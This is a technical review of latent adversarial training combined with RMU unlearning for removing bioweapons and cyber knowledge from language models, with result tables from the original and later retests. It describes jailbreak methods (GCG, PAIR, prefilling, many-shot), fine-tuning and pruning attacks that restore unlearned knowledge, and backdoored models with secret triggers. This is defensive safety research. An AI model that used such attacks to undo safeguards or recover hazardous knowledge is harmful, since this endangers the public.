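The first layer is a perfect solution for ordinary RMU, but the attacker can halve its output. The second ignores its input, so attacks have no effect, but its output on the retain text misses the correct output by 6.5.

No other choice of w and b solves the problem. The output has to be 6.5 for every input from 0.5 to 1.5, which a straight line can do only if it is flat, and a flat line ruins the retain text. If training keeps b at 0 to protect the retain text, the largest miss under attack is smallest when w = 6.5. Ordinary RMU already produces that layer, so adding an attacker would change nothing.

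A non-linear layer does better. Suppose its output is 0 for negative inputs, rises as 13·a up to a = 0.5, and stays at 6.5 from there on. This function meets all the requirements and needs only two simple neurons. One adds 13·a above zero, and the other subtracts 13·(a − 0.5) above 0.5. RMU trains feed-forward blocks, which contain non-linear neurons that can produce such bends. Mądry and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers, which needed considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered pictures.

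The drawback of the bend is that the line between the two kinds of text is now twice as steep. A harmless passage that arrives as a = 0.1, because it shares some vocabulary with virology, leaves as 1.3 instead of 0.65. In general, the slope must be at least 6.5/(1 − ε), which is 13 when ε is 0.5 and 65 when ε is 0.9. When ε reaches 1, the attacker can make forget text look exactly like retain text, and no layer of any shape can treat them differently. This may be what happened when Sheshadri and colleagues used too large an ε two layers earlier.

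The model could also resist the attack without a bend. Layers 5 and 6 are trainable too, so they could send the forget text to layer 7 as a = 13 instead of a = 1. With w = 0.5 and b = 0, the output is still 6.5, and a shift of 0.5 now lowers it only to 6.25. Since ε is a fixed length, making hazardous activations longer weakens the attacker without changing what the model knows. A real layer has 4,096 inputs and outputs, and we cannot tell from this example which of these solutions training finds.

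### Attacker and defender pursue different losses

The attacker in RMU-LAT tries to make the model predict the text well, whereas the example so far has assumed that it tries to miss 6.5 by as much as possible. With w = 6.5 and b = 0, the attacker can lower the input to 0.5, giving 3.25, or raise it to 1.5, giving 9.75. Both outputs miss the target by 3.25, so they would be equally good for an attacker that maximised the forget loss. Now suppose that the original model's output for this text was 1, and that later layers predict the text best from values near 1. The real attacker would then choose 3.25, because 9.75 is even further from the values the later layers can use.

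Adversarial training is usually a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss, but it doesn't have to be. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, notes that an attacker may benefit only from particular mistakes. RMU-LAT isn't zero-sum, because the attacker lowers a text-prediction loss while the defender lowers a distance between activations. Sheshadri and colleagues' other weapons-knowledge method comes much closer, because the attacker raises the probability of each token in the forget text and the defender lowers the same probability.

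*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) makes a good argument for giving the attacker and defender separate losses. Researchers care about how often a classifier is wrong, but they train on a smoother stand-in because error counts have no useful gradient. An attacker that maximises the stand-in can miss real errors. For example, with 100 labels, one attack might leave the correct label with a probability of 1.1% and every other label with 1% or less. Another might leave the correct label with 49.9% and a wrong one with 50.1%. The standard loss is about 4.5 for the first attack and 0.7 for the second, so the attacker chooses the first, even though only the second makes the classifier wrong. Robey and colleagues conclude that the attacker should target actual errors and that the defender can keep using the stand-in.

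By the same reasoning, an attacker that restores text prediction is a better opponent for RMU than one that maximises distance from a random vector, because the aim is to stop the model from using the knowledge, wherever its activations are. However, Robey and colleagues' defender minimises an upper bound on the error rate, so lowering that bound is certain to limit errors. For the same guarantee, RMU-LAT would need a similar link between the distance to c·u and the model's ability to predict hazardous text.

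Shkabrii and colleagues have since proved part of such a link. They measure the statistical dependence between a batch's activations and the tokens that come next, and show that it can't exceed a certain multiple of RMU's forget loss. If every activation is close to c·u, the activations contain little information about the next token. The same should hold for shifted activations if the loss is small with δ added. But the multiple may be large, and the later layers could amplify the small differences that remain.

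Because the attacker and defender have separate losses, RMU-LAT also lacks the guarantee that ordinary adversarial training offers. Step 3 holds δ fixed while the weights change. This is a sound way to reduce the worst case in a zero-sum game, where δ is by construction the shift that raises the defender's loss most. In RMU-LAT, δ usually isn't that shift. A low forget loss at the end of training shows that layer 7 reaches c·u under the shifts the attacker chose, but not whether it does so under other shifts of the same length.

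Another difficulty is that the attacker could insert the answer into the activation instead of reviving what the model had learned. It computes δ separately for each text, has access to the next token because the forget text contains it, and can adjust 4,096 numbers per token. Part of the training would then go into blocking inserted answers, which is of little use against an attacker who doesn't already know them. When Che and colleagues attacked finished models, they avoided this problem by requiring one attack to work for every prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues list such attacks as future work and suggest that they might better target the main mechanisms behind unwanted output.

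The attacker may also grow weaker as training succeeds. Dang and colleagues' argument about GCG applies to it because δ can influence the prediction only through layer 7's output. As layer 7 learns to send every shifted activation to c·u, δ has less effect on that output, and the gradient that PGD follows shrinks. If the output is flat across the range of allowed shifts, the method has produced the robustness it is meant to produce. If it is flat only around the points where PGD starts, useful shifts may remain that PGD can't find, and later steps train the model against a weak attacker. Restarting PGD from many random points, as Mądry and colleagues did with images, would help distinguish these cases.

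## What gains did the original experiments report?

Sheshadri and colleagues tested RMU-LAT on one model, Zephyr-7B, and against one attack, a short round of fine-tuning. Before the attack, RMU-LAT lowered weapons-knowledge scores to the level of guessing, which RMU alone did not, but it also reduced general ability slightly more than RMU did. The attack then raised both models' scores by nearly the same amount, so RMU-LAT's scores stayed lower mainly because they had started lower. The paper also reports gains against jailbreaks and backdoors, but in Llama models trained for other purposes.

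### The four methods and the attack

The weapons-knowledge experiment compared RMU and RMU-LAT with an older method, gradient ascent (GA), and a version of it with a latent attacker (GA-LAT). GA reverses ordinary training on forget text by lowering p, the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. In its simplest form, it does this by increasing −log p, which has no upper limit. Lowering p from 1% to 0.01% increases −log p as much as lowering it from 100% to 1%, so training can keep damaging the model long after it has stopped predicting the text.

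Sheshadri and colleagues used a gentler version that minimises −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives a token. This loss is about 2.3 when p is 90% but only 0.01 when p is 1%, so once a token is improbable, lowering p further barely reduces the loss. They combined this with ordinary training on WikiText. In GA-LAT, the attacker shifts the model's activations to raise p, and the defender trains the model to lower p while the shift is in place.

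For GA and GA-LAT, the researchers also trained small add-on matrices (LoRA) instead of training the feed-forward weights directly, as they did for RMU and RMU-LAT. Comparing each method with its own LAT version is therefore safer than comparing GA with RMU.

They trained three models with each method, using a different random seed each time, and tested them on WMDP-Bio, WMDP-Cyber and two tests of general ability, MMLU and AGIEval. AGIEval consists of questions from exams written for people, such as university entrance tests. Each evaluation used 1,000 samples.

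The relearning attack requires access to the weights but almost no data. For each subject, the researchers fine-tuned the unlearned model for up to 20 steps on two passages drawn at random from the forget set. They measured WMDP accuracy after 5, 10 and 20 steps and reported the highest score, as if the attacker had stopped at the best of those points. Taking the highest of three noisy measurements also tends to inflate each reported score a little.

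The table gives all the results as percentages of questions answered correctly. The ± figures are standard errors over the three runs.

| Model | MMLU | AGIEval | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | Bio after relearning | Cyber after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 59.9 | 39.5 | 62.5 | 43.2 | not tested | not tested |
| GA | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 30.2 ± 0.5 | 37.4 ± 4.8 | 30.1 ± 0.3 | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 42.2 ± 0.9 |
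| GA-LAT | 56.6 ± 0.5 | 32.1 ± 6.0 | 26.9 ± 3.0 | 29.6 ± 3.6 | 55.4 ± 3.8 | 40.0 ± 1.1 |
| RMU | 59.2 ± 0.2 | 35.8 ± 0.2 | 31.9 ± 2.7 | 28.4 ± 0.8 | 50.3 ± 5.8 | 35.0 ± 1.2 |
| RMU-LAT | 58.0 ± 0.4 | 33.7 ± 0.6 | 25.0 ± 0.8 | 24.4 ± 0.8 | 43.0 ± 7.4 | 31.0 ± 2.0 |

### Lower scores, at some cost

Adding the attacker to RMU lowered accuracy before relearning by a further 6.9 points on biology and 4.0 on cybersecurity, leaving both at chance. General ability also fell, by 1.2 points on MMLU and 2.1 on AGIEval.

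The standard errors roughly indicate how far to trust these differences. The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, so for biology it is √(2.7² + 0.8²), or 2.8 points. With only three runs per method, a difference has to be nearly three times its standard error to be statistically significant by the usual test. The cybersecurity gain (3.5 times) and the AGIEval loss (3.3 times) meet that threshold, while the biology gain (2.4 times) and the MMLU loss (2.7 times) are slightly below it. The gains and losses are therefore about equally well supported, and all four are probably real.

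RMU-LAT lowered the AGIEval score by 5.8 points in total, or about 15% of the original score. RMU alone had already lowered it by 3.7 points. The total loss on MMLU was only 1.9 points, so MMLU alone understates how much the method reduces general capability.

It is also unclear how much of the gain required an attacker. Dang and colleagues' Adaptive RMU, which has no attacker, also brought both scores to about chance, though it lowered MMLU slightly more. The two comparisons come from different laboratories, but strengthening RMU seems to produce much of the same improvement.

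Sheshadri and colleagues tuned RMU-LAT's perturbation bound and layer but kept the published settings for RMU, which gave RMU-LAT more chances to do well. They say they care about the whole trade-off between general ability and robustness, since different developers will want different balances, but they report only one point on it for each method. A fairer test would also tune RMU and compare the two methods at the same MMLU score.

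Adding the attacker to gradient ascent (GA) appeared to reduce the side effects. GA lost 11.9 points on MMLU, while GA-LAT lost only 3.3. GA-LAT also scored 10.5 points lower than GA on WMDP-Bio. On WMDP-Cyber, however, the margin was 0.5 points, with a standard error of 3.6, and the AGIEval difference of 1.9 points was also well within the noise. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that GA-LAT beat GA "by a large margin under all evaluations".

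To keep training stable, the researchers mixed in ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and helpful answers. Their appendix describes this for GA-LAT, but the main text leaves it unclear whether plain GA received it too. If it did not, the Alpaca data could account for part of the MMLU improvement.

### What two passages brought back

Fine-tuning on two passages undid much of the unlearning in every case. The GA models recovered almost completely and finished half a point above the original Zephyr on biology. The RMU models recovered less but still regained 18.4 points on biology. The next table shows the points regained and the share of the gap recovered, calculated from the mean scores.

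| Method | Bio, points regained | Bio, share of gap | Cyber, points regained | Cyber, share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 25.6 | 102% | 12.1 | 92% |
| GA-LAT | 28.5 | 80% | 10.4 | 76% |
| RMU | 18.4 | 60% | 6.6 | 45% |
| RMU-LAT | 18.0 | 48% | 6.6 | 35% |

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that LAT makes models more resistant to relearning. Their main evidence is that the attack closed an average of 74.7% of the gap without LAT and 59.9% with it. The first figure averages the four shares for gradient ascent (GA) and RMU, and the second averages the four for GA-LAT and RMU-LAT. LAT reduced the average share from about 52% to 42% for RMU and from 97% to 78% for GA. The combined figures therefore overstate both how much of RMU's unlearning the attack undid and how much LAT helped RMU.

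The results are less favourable to LAT when measured in points regained. On cybersecurity, RMU and RMU-LAT both regained 6.6 points, rising from 28.4% to 35.0% and from 24.4% to 31.0% respectively. On biology, RMU regained 18.4 points and RMU-LAT 18.0. RMU-LAT regained a smaller share of its lost accuracy mainly because it had lost more. Averaged over all the methods and both subjects, models without LAT regained 15.7 points and models with it 15.9.

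The gain still has value for a defender, because an attacker who fine-tunes an RMU-LAT model ends up with a less accurate model than one who fine-tunes an RMU model, and the final accuracy matters more than the size of the rise. But "more resistant to relearning" suggests that knowledge returns more slowly, and there is little sign of that for RMU. RMU-LAT's advantage before the attack (6.9 and 4.0 points) was about the same afterwards (7.3 and 4.0).

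Comparing the share of lost points each model regained may still be useful if a given amount of fine-tuning tends to undo a fixed proportion of what unlearning suppressed. RMU-LAT suppressed more than RMU, so it should then have regained more. At RMU's rates of recovery, it would have regained about 22.5 points on biology instead of 18.0, and 8.4 on cybersecurity instead of 6.6. On that assumption, latent adversarial training did provide some resistance, worth about 4.5 points on biology and 1.8 on cybersecurity. We can't tell from the experiment whether the assumption is right. For gradient ascent, shares are clearly the better measure, because those models had regained nearly everything they lost and had little room to rise further.

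Random variation is a bigger problem for the biology result. After relearning, RMU scored 50.3 ± 5.8 and RMU-LAT scored 43.0 ± 7.4. The difference is 7.3 points with a standard error of 9.4, so it could easily arise even if LAT had no effect. The standard errors imply that single runs of the same method typically differed from their average by 10 points or more. Some of this variation may come from which two passages the attack happened to draw.

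If the true difference were 7.3 points and runs varied this much, an experiment would need around 40 runs of each method to have a good chance of detecting it. Attacking both models with the same pairs of passages might reduce that number.

The cybersecurity difference after relearning is 4.0 points with a standard error of 2.3, which is more suggestive but still not statistically significant. GA-LAT's advantages over GA (7.6 points on biology and 2.2 on cybersecurity) are not significant either. All four differences favour LAT, which is better evidence than any one alone, but they are not four independent tests because the researchers removed both subjects from the same models.

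In their introduction, Sheshadri and colleagues also say that LAT substantially reduces the sample efficiency of relearning, meaning that an attacker would need more data to achieve the same result. But they used two passages in every attack, so they measured how much accuracy that amount of data restored, not how much data it would take to restore a given accuracy. With more passages, an attacker might erase the difference between RMU and RMU-LAT or widen it. The abstract of the journal version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, still describes the unlearning as more robust to relearning.

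The choice of unlearning method mattered more than the latent attacker. After the attack, the plain RMU model scored 50.3% on biology and 35.0% on cybersecurity, about five points below GA-LAT in each subject, and it had kept more general ability. Sheshadri and colleagues call current unlearning methods "surprisingly brittle" and say their resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples could be much improved.

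### Jailbreaks

The team tested the weapons-knowledge models only against relearning. The paper reports no jailbreaks or embedding-space attacks against them, and no test of whether the finished RMU-LAT model withstands new latent attacks like those used in its training. The evidence on other attacks comes from different models. The team's *LLM LAT* page on Hugging Face lists the Zephyr model, which had biology and cybersecurity knowledge removed, separately from the Llama models for the jailbreak, backdoor and Harry Potter experiments.

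For jailbreaks, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B-chat further refusal training and compared several ways of strengthening it. One added an attacker that alters the token embeddings during training. Another added both that attacker and latent attackers at four layers. They then tried direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak:

- PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request
- prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer
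- AutoPrompt and GCG, which search for effective strings of tokens
- many-shot jailbreaking combined with GCG, in which the attacker also fills the prompt with examples of compliance

Averaged over the six tests, attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time after plain refusal training, 1.7% after training with the embedding attacker, and 1.1% after training with both the embedding and latent attackers. Most of the improvement therefore came from attacking the embeddings, which is not part of RMU-LAT. An automated grader based on GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers estimate that in some cases most of the successes it counted were false positives. A second grader counted more successes, averaging 7.2% with the embedding attacker alone and 3.6% with both, so adding the latent attackers made a larger difference by its count.

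The clearest advantage of targeted latent adversarial training was that it took less computation. R2D2, an established defence that trains a model against strings found by GCG, needed more than 700 times as many passes through the model and let attacks succeed 2.9% of the time on average. MMLU scores for all the trained models were within about two and a half points of the original's 46.4%. The team could still find jailbreaks by hand for the Llama-3 models they trained with both attackers.

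### Targeted and untargeted attackers

Sheshadri and colleagues also compared their targeted attacker with the untargeted kind that Casper and colleagues had used, but only for refusal training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The untargeted attacker was optimized to stop the model from refusing, while the targeted one was optimized to make it give the harmful answer. In both versions, the model was also trained against attacks on its embeddings. The table gives MMLU scores and the success rates of three attacks, in percent.

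| Training | MMLU | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.8 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 19.7 |
| Refusal training | 63.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 3.9 |
| With untargeted LAT | 63.6 | 9.9 | 37.5 | 7.6 |
| With targeted LAT | 61.3 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 |

Untargeted LAT made the model more vulnerable to prefilling and GCG than refusal training alone did. Targeted LAT improved on refusal training against all three attacks, but its MMLU score fell by 2.6 points, compared with 0.3 for the untargeted version. The two versions were nearly equal against direct requests, AutoPrompt and the many-shot attack, which almost never worked against either.

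One likely reason for the large difference on prefilling is that this attack puts the model partway into a harmful answer, which is similar to the situations that a targeted attacker, but not necessarily an untargeted one, creates during training.

This is good evidence that the target matters for refusals. It doesn't show whether the target also matters for RMU, because the researchers did not train an RMU model against an untargeted attacker.

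### Backdoors

The paper's largest improvement was in removing backdoors. The researchers started with five Llama-2 models, each of which gave harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret trigger phrase. They trained these models without the triggers, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make a model favour the better one. A separate model then scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones.

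With the trigger present, the five models' average score was −9.3 before training, −6.3 after DPO and +1.9 after DPO with targeted LAT. DPO alone made the backdoor slightly worse in one model. Without the trigger, scores were nearly the same for both kinds of training (4.0 and 3.9).

The researchers repeated the experiment with approximate reconstructions of the triggers, as if testers had partly identified them. This helped both methods, but DPO alone still averaged −5.0, compared with +2.6 for DPO with LAT. Adding LAT usually lowered MMLU scores by less than one point relative to DPO alone, although one model lost 2.3 points.

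These results support the original motive for latent attacks, which was to train against failures whose triggers the developer doesn't know. But removing a backdoor is a narrower problem than removing weapons knowledge. A model with a backdoor already behaves as the developer wants when the trigger is absent, so training can strengthen that behaviour to cover inputs with the trigger. Unlearning virology means breaking abilities that the model uses whenever the subject comes up.

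### Forgetting Harry Potter

The paper comes closest to testing unlearned models with prompts in an experiment on Harry Potter, again with Llama-2-7B-chat. The unlearning method replaces names and details in the books with generic ones and trains the model on the altered text. The researchers added a penalty for predicting the original text, and then a latent attack designed to restore those predictions.

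The researchers measured how much the model's continuations of a passage revealed about the Harry Potter books. GPT-4 scored each continuation 1 if it contained details found only in Harry Potter, 0.2 if it merely had similar themes, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average scores as percentages. In variants of the basic test, the researchers translated the prompts into Spanish, added a jailbreak prompt, or supplied a summary or short extract of the books to aid recall.

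| Model | MMLU | Basic | Spanish | Jailbreak | Summary | Extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7 | 53.3 | 68.3 | 46.3 | 57.5 | 70.5 |
| Original unlearning method | 46.3 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 3.7 |
| With penalty | 45.6 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 11.6 | 3.2 |
| With penalty and LAT | 43.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

LAT reduced the familiarity score in all five tests, most clearly when the prompt included a summary. But the reductions were small in absolute terms, because the simpler methods had already removed most of the familiarity. LAT also lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. The researchers did not fine-tune these models to see whether the knowledge returned.

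One variation limited the attacker's shifts using a distance measure corrected for the uneven spread of activations, and trained the model through LoRA. This weakened the unlearning. With a summary in the prompt, the LAT model scored 11.9%, compared with 8.5% for the original unlearning method under the same training setup.

The Harry Potter results do not show that RMU-LAT resists jailbreaks, because the two experiments used different models and unlearning methods. The Harry Potter experiment also graded free text, while the RMU-LAT experiment graded multiple-choice answers. In addition, the Harry Potter training penalises the same predictions that its attacker tries to restore, whereas RMU-LAT trains activations towards a random vector. Researchers later tested RMU-LAT itself with prompts and other attacks.

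### Tuning and model size

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that LAT can be hard to configure. They had to choose the layer, dataset and perturbation size, and they also needed ordinary fine-tuning between adversarial steps and special handling of numerical errors to keep training stable. Training became unstable when they tried to combine latent attacks with R2D2, and they left that combination to future work. A developer who applies RMU-LAT to a new model should expect to repeat the search for good settings, and may get weaker results without it.

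The original experiments tested only one type of latent attack, a bounded perturbation of the residual stream found by PGD. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the weapons-knowledge results come from a single seven-billion-parameter model, Zephyr. RMU needed very different settings on the larger Yi-34B, so there is little reason to expect the perturbation bound used for Zephyr to suit larger models.

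## Did the gains hold when the combined method was retested?

Two later studies trained RMU-LAT on a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and neither reproduced its advantage over RMU. In the first, RMU-LAT removed less biology knowledge than RMU did, and its accuracy after attacks was also higher than RMU's. In the second, adding the latent attacker did not consistently improve resistance to fine-tuning or markedly improve resistance to jailbreaks. However, the second study reused the first study's RMU-LAT settings, which may not have suited the method.

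### Eight methods and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues retested RMU-LAT in the course of studying whether tampering attacks could reveal weaknesses that a tester's prompts had missed. The worst answer a tester gets from a model shows only that the model can behave at least that badly, so they proposed testing models under more strain than they would meet in use, as engineers do with buildings. They needed many unlearned models for this and made them with eight methods, including RMU-LAT.

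Three of the researchers, Stephen Casper, Aidan Ewart and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, had also worked on the original LAT paper, so the retest is only partly independent. If anything, their involvement makes an unfavourable result more convincing, since they knew the method well and had no obvious reason to want it to fail.

Besides RMU and RMU-LAT, the team used six methods:

- gradient difference, which trains the model to predict forget text badly and retain text well
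- RepNoise, which makes activations on forget text resemble random noise
- erasure of language memory (ELM), which trains the model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject
- representation rerouting (RR), which turns activations on forget text at right angles to their original direction
- tampering attack resistance (TAR), which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training
- PullBack and proJect (PB&J), which projects activations in ways that do the most damage on forget text and the least elsewhere

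The team used the same 1,600 biology passages for every method and saved eight checkpoints for each, which are copies of the model at evenly spaced points in its training. This produced 64 models, all now public. The team added a TAR model from another group and ran 11 attacks on each of the 65. The last column gives the team's count of how many times each attack ran text through the model.

| Attack | What it changes | Forward passes |
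|---|---|---|
| GCG | Text, by a search that follows gradients | 5,120–25,600 |
| AutoPrompt | Text, by a similar search | 2,560–12,800 |
| BEAST | Text, by a search for strings the model finds likely | 630 |
| PAIR | Text, which a second language model writes and revises | 1,920 |
| Human prompt | Text, which the researchers wrote by trial and error | 0 |
| Embedding attack | Token embeddings | 600 |
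| Latent attack | Activations at layer 5 | 600 |
| Pruning | Weights, by deleting the least important 15% | 224 |
| Benign fine-tuning | Weights, using Wikipedia text | 1–16 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Weights, through small add-on matrices, using biology papers | 1–16 |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights, using biology papers | 1–16 |

The first five are input-space attacks and the other six are tampering attacks. The researchers used 64 held-out WMDP-Bio questions for the attacks that don't involve fine-tuning.

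The researchers adapted some of the attacks because each had to work for every question. In BEAST, for example, they placed the added string between the question and the four options, because a search with access to the options might put the answer in the string. They also tried translating the questions and filling the prompt with many examples, but left out both attacks because these consistently failed.

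The embedding and latent attacks alter only the standard sentence that introduces the questions, but this change can affect the rest of the prompt. Of the 11 attacks, the latent attack is the closest to the attacker in RMU-LAT's training, but it acts at layer 5 instead of just before layer 7. It also needs a single shift that helps with all the questions, while the attacker in training uses a new one for each text.

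### RMU-LAT finished behind RMU

For each method, the team reported the checkpoint with the best balance between forgetting and general ability. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, except for MT-Bench, which is scored out of ten.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | After best input-space attack | After best tampering attack | MMLU | AGIEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
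| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 41 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 42 | 6.8 |
| RMU-LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 60 | 39 | 7.1 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 52 | 32 | 1.3 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 59 | 37 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 | 37 | 7.6 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 44 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 31 | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 63 | 40 | 7.8 |

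RMU-LAT performed worse than RMU on WMDP-Bio, where lower accuracy indicates better unlearning. The model's accuracy was 6 points higher with RMU-LAT than with RMU before any attack, 5 points higher after the best input-space attack, and 7 points higher after the best tampering attack.

The best input-space attack recovered about 18% of the gap for both methods (8 of 44 points for RMU and 7 of 38 for RMU-LAT). Part of that gain may not be recovered knowledge, because the best prompt attack also added 5 points to the score of the original model, which had no knowledge removed. A string that helps with the test format, for example, could raise both scores.

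Tampering did far more damage, recovering 31 of the 44 points lost under RMU (70%) and 32 of the 38 lost under RMU-LAT (84%). It raised the original model's score by only one point, so these attacks mainly undid the unlearning rather than improving test performance in general.

The choice of questions probably doesn't explain why RMU did better. With about 1,200 questions, the 6-point difference before attack and the 7-point difference after tampering are both more than three times their standard errors. But those errors don't include variation between training runs. Each method's eight checkpoints are stages of a single run, so they don't show how much a second run would have differed.

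RMU-LAT still compares reasonably well with the other methods on resistance to tampering. Judging by their MT-Bench scores, gradient difference and TAR left the model barely able to write. Of the remaining six methods, plain RMU had the lowest accuracy after the best tampering attack, which made it a hard baseline to beat in this experiment. RMU-LAT tied with PB&J for second lowest. ELM started with the lowest accuracy but went back up to 71%.

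### Working out the unlearning score

Che and colleagues chose which checkpoint to report by an unlearning score, which is 0 for the original model and 1 for a model that has dropped to guessing on WMDP-Bio without losing any general ability:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − 0.25)

General ability is a weighted average, with a quarter of the weight on MMLU, a quarter on AGIEval and half on MT-Bench. The team gave MT-Bench more weight because it is the only one of the three that tests whether a model can still write fluently. With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the averages are:

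original: 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.6525

RMU: 0.25 × 0.59 + 0.25 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.5925

RMU-LAT: 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.39 + 0.5 × 0.71 = 0.6025

RMU therefore lost 0.06 of general ability and RMU-LAT lost 0.05. Their unlearning scores are:

RMU: (0.44 − 0.06) / 0.45 = 0.84

RMU-LAT: (0.38 − 0.05) / 0.45 = 0.73

RMU-LAT preserved slightly more general ability than RMU, which raised its score by about 0.02, but it removed less knowledge, which lowered its score by about 0.13. RR had the highest score (0.96), followed by ELM (0.95), PB&J (0.85) and RMU. RMU-LAT ranked sixth of the eight methods.

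The score takes no account of attacks. If a later RMU-LAT checkpoint had lower general ability but resisted tampering better, this way of choosing would have passed over it. The formula does put a limit on how good such a checkpoint could have been. Suppose one had reached 25% on WMDP-Bio, as RMU-LAT did on Zephyr. The team would have reported it unless it had lost at least 0.12 of general ability, more than twice what the reported checkpoint lost. With MMLU and AGIEval unchanged, that would mean a fall in MT-Bench from 7.8 to 5.4. In this run, then, RMU-LAT either never reached the level of guessing or did so at a much higher price than on Zephyr. (Sheshadri's team did not report MT-Bench for those models, so the comparison is a rough one.)

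### How short were the fine-tuning attacks?

According to the paper's abstract, 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning can undo the best unlearning methods. The main text says every attack used at most 128 examples. The appendix lists longer attacks.

| Attack | Text used | Passages | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning 1 | Forget set | 400 | 25 |
| Full fine-tuning 2 | Forget set | 64 | 16 |
| Full fine-tuning 3 | Harmless biology papers | 64 | 2 |
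| Full fine-tuning 4 | Harmless biology papers | 64 | 1 |
| LoRA 1 | Forget set | 400 | 50 |
| LoRA 2 | Harmless biology papers | 400 | 50 |
| LoRA 3 | Forget set | 64 | 16 |
| LoRA 4 | Harmless biology papers | 64 | 16 |
| Benign LoRA | Wikipedia | 400 | 50 |

Four of the nine attacks exceed both limits. The first row also gives 25 steps, but the appendix specifies two passes through 400 passages at 16 per step, which would take 50. The results table doesn't show which attack raised RMU-LAT to 64%, so that attack may have taken anywhere from one step to 50.

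This affects the headline result more than the practical conclusion. Fifty steps on 400 short passages is still very little fine-tuning, and even the shortest attack was alarming. A single step on 64 passages of harmless biology raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR must have been one of the two exceptions, since no tampering attack raised its accuracy by more than 8 points, so at most one of the other seven methods, which include RMU and RMU-LAT, gained less than 25 points.

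These attacks also used 32 to 200 times as many passages as the first test of RMU-LAT, in which Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned on two. They are a better guide to what a determined person could do, while the two-passage attack tests whether the knowledge can be recovered with very little data.

### Activations, pruning and a secret attack

Fine-tuning was generally the most effective kind of tampering. The most that any tampering attack regained from RMU-LAT was 32 points, a limit that also covers the embedding attack, the latent attack and pruning. None of the five input-space attacks regained more than 7. The 32-point maximum doesn't show whether RMU-LAT resisted the latent attack better than RMU did. That comparison would be especially useful because it would show whether the training at least protects against the kind of attack it simulates.

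Across the 65 models, those vulnerable to prompts were usually also vulnerable to the embedding attack, the latent attack, pruning and benign fine-tuning. Their vulnerability to fine-tuning on biology papers was largely separate. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in the attacks' success, and the largest mainly separated biology fine-tuning from the other attacks.

Latent adversarial training could make unlearned models more resistant to shifted activations without making them much more resistant to fine-tuning, if the two kinds of resistance are largely separate. The evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing eight methods, not from measuring the effect of adding a latent attacker to any one of them.

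Fine-tuning also gave a cautious estimate of the danger from prompts. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of the full and LoRA fine-tuning attacks regained at least as much accuracy as the best input-space attack. But the input-space attacks may have been too similar to one another to show how well a truly new one would work. The two most effective, GCG and AutoPrompt, use much the same search, and their success across the models had a correlation of 0.88.

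As a harder test, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, ran a private input-space attack. The co-authors who trained the unlearned models did not know how the attack worked, so they could not have prepared the models for it. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Pruning and benign fine-tuning still predicted how well the private attack would do, though less accurately than for the public attacks.

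The institute also supplied a separate biology test. Models with higher WMDP-Bio scores tended to do better on it (correlation 0.64), but an attack's success in raising a model's WMDP-Bio score was a poor predictor of the model's result on the institute's test. This is another reason not to treat a WMDP-Bio score of 64% as a direct measure of the danger from an attacked RMU-LAT model.

### A second retest

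Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared 12 unlearning methods, again on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and WMDP-Bio. None of them had worked on the original LAT paper. They tested RMU-LAT against four kinds of attack:

- relearning, with 100 steps of fine-tuning on the forget set at four passages per step
- fine-tuning on unrelated tasks (school mathematics problems, film-review sentiment and logical relations between sentences), with 250 steps of 32 examples each
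- a version of GCG that Łucki and colleagues had strengthened for use against unlearned models
- quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits and so alters the weights slightly without teaching the model anything

Four of the 12 methods included some protection against attack: RMU-LAT, TAR, and two versions of negative preference optimization (NPO), a method that makes the forget text less probable than it was under the original model. Fan and colleagues report that protection consistently improved resistance to both relearning and unrelated fine-tuning, except in RMU-LAT, which did not consistently do better than plain RMU. The other three methods also became much more resistant to jailbreaks, but RMU-LAT did not.

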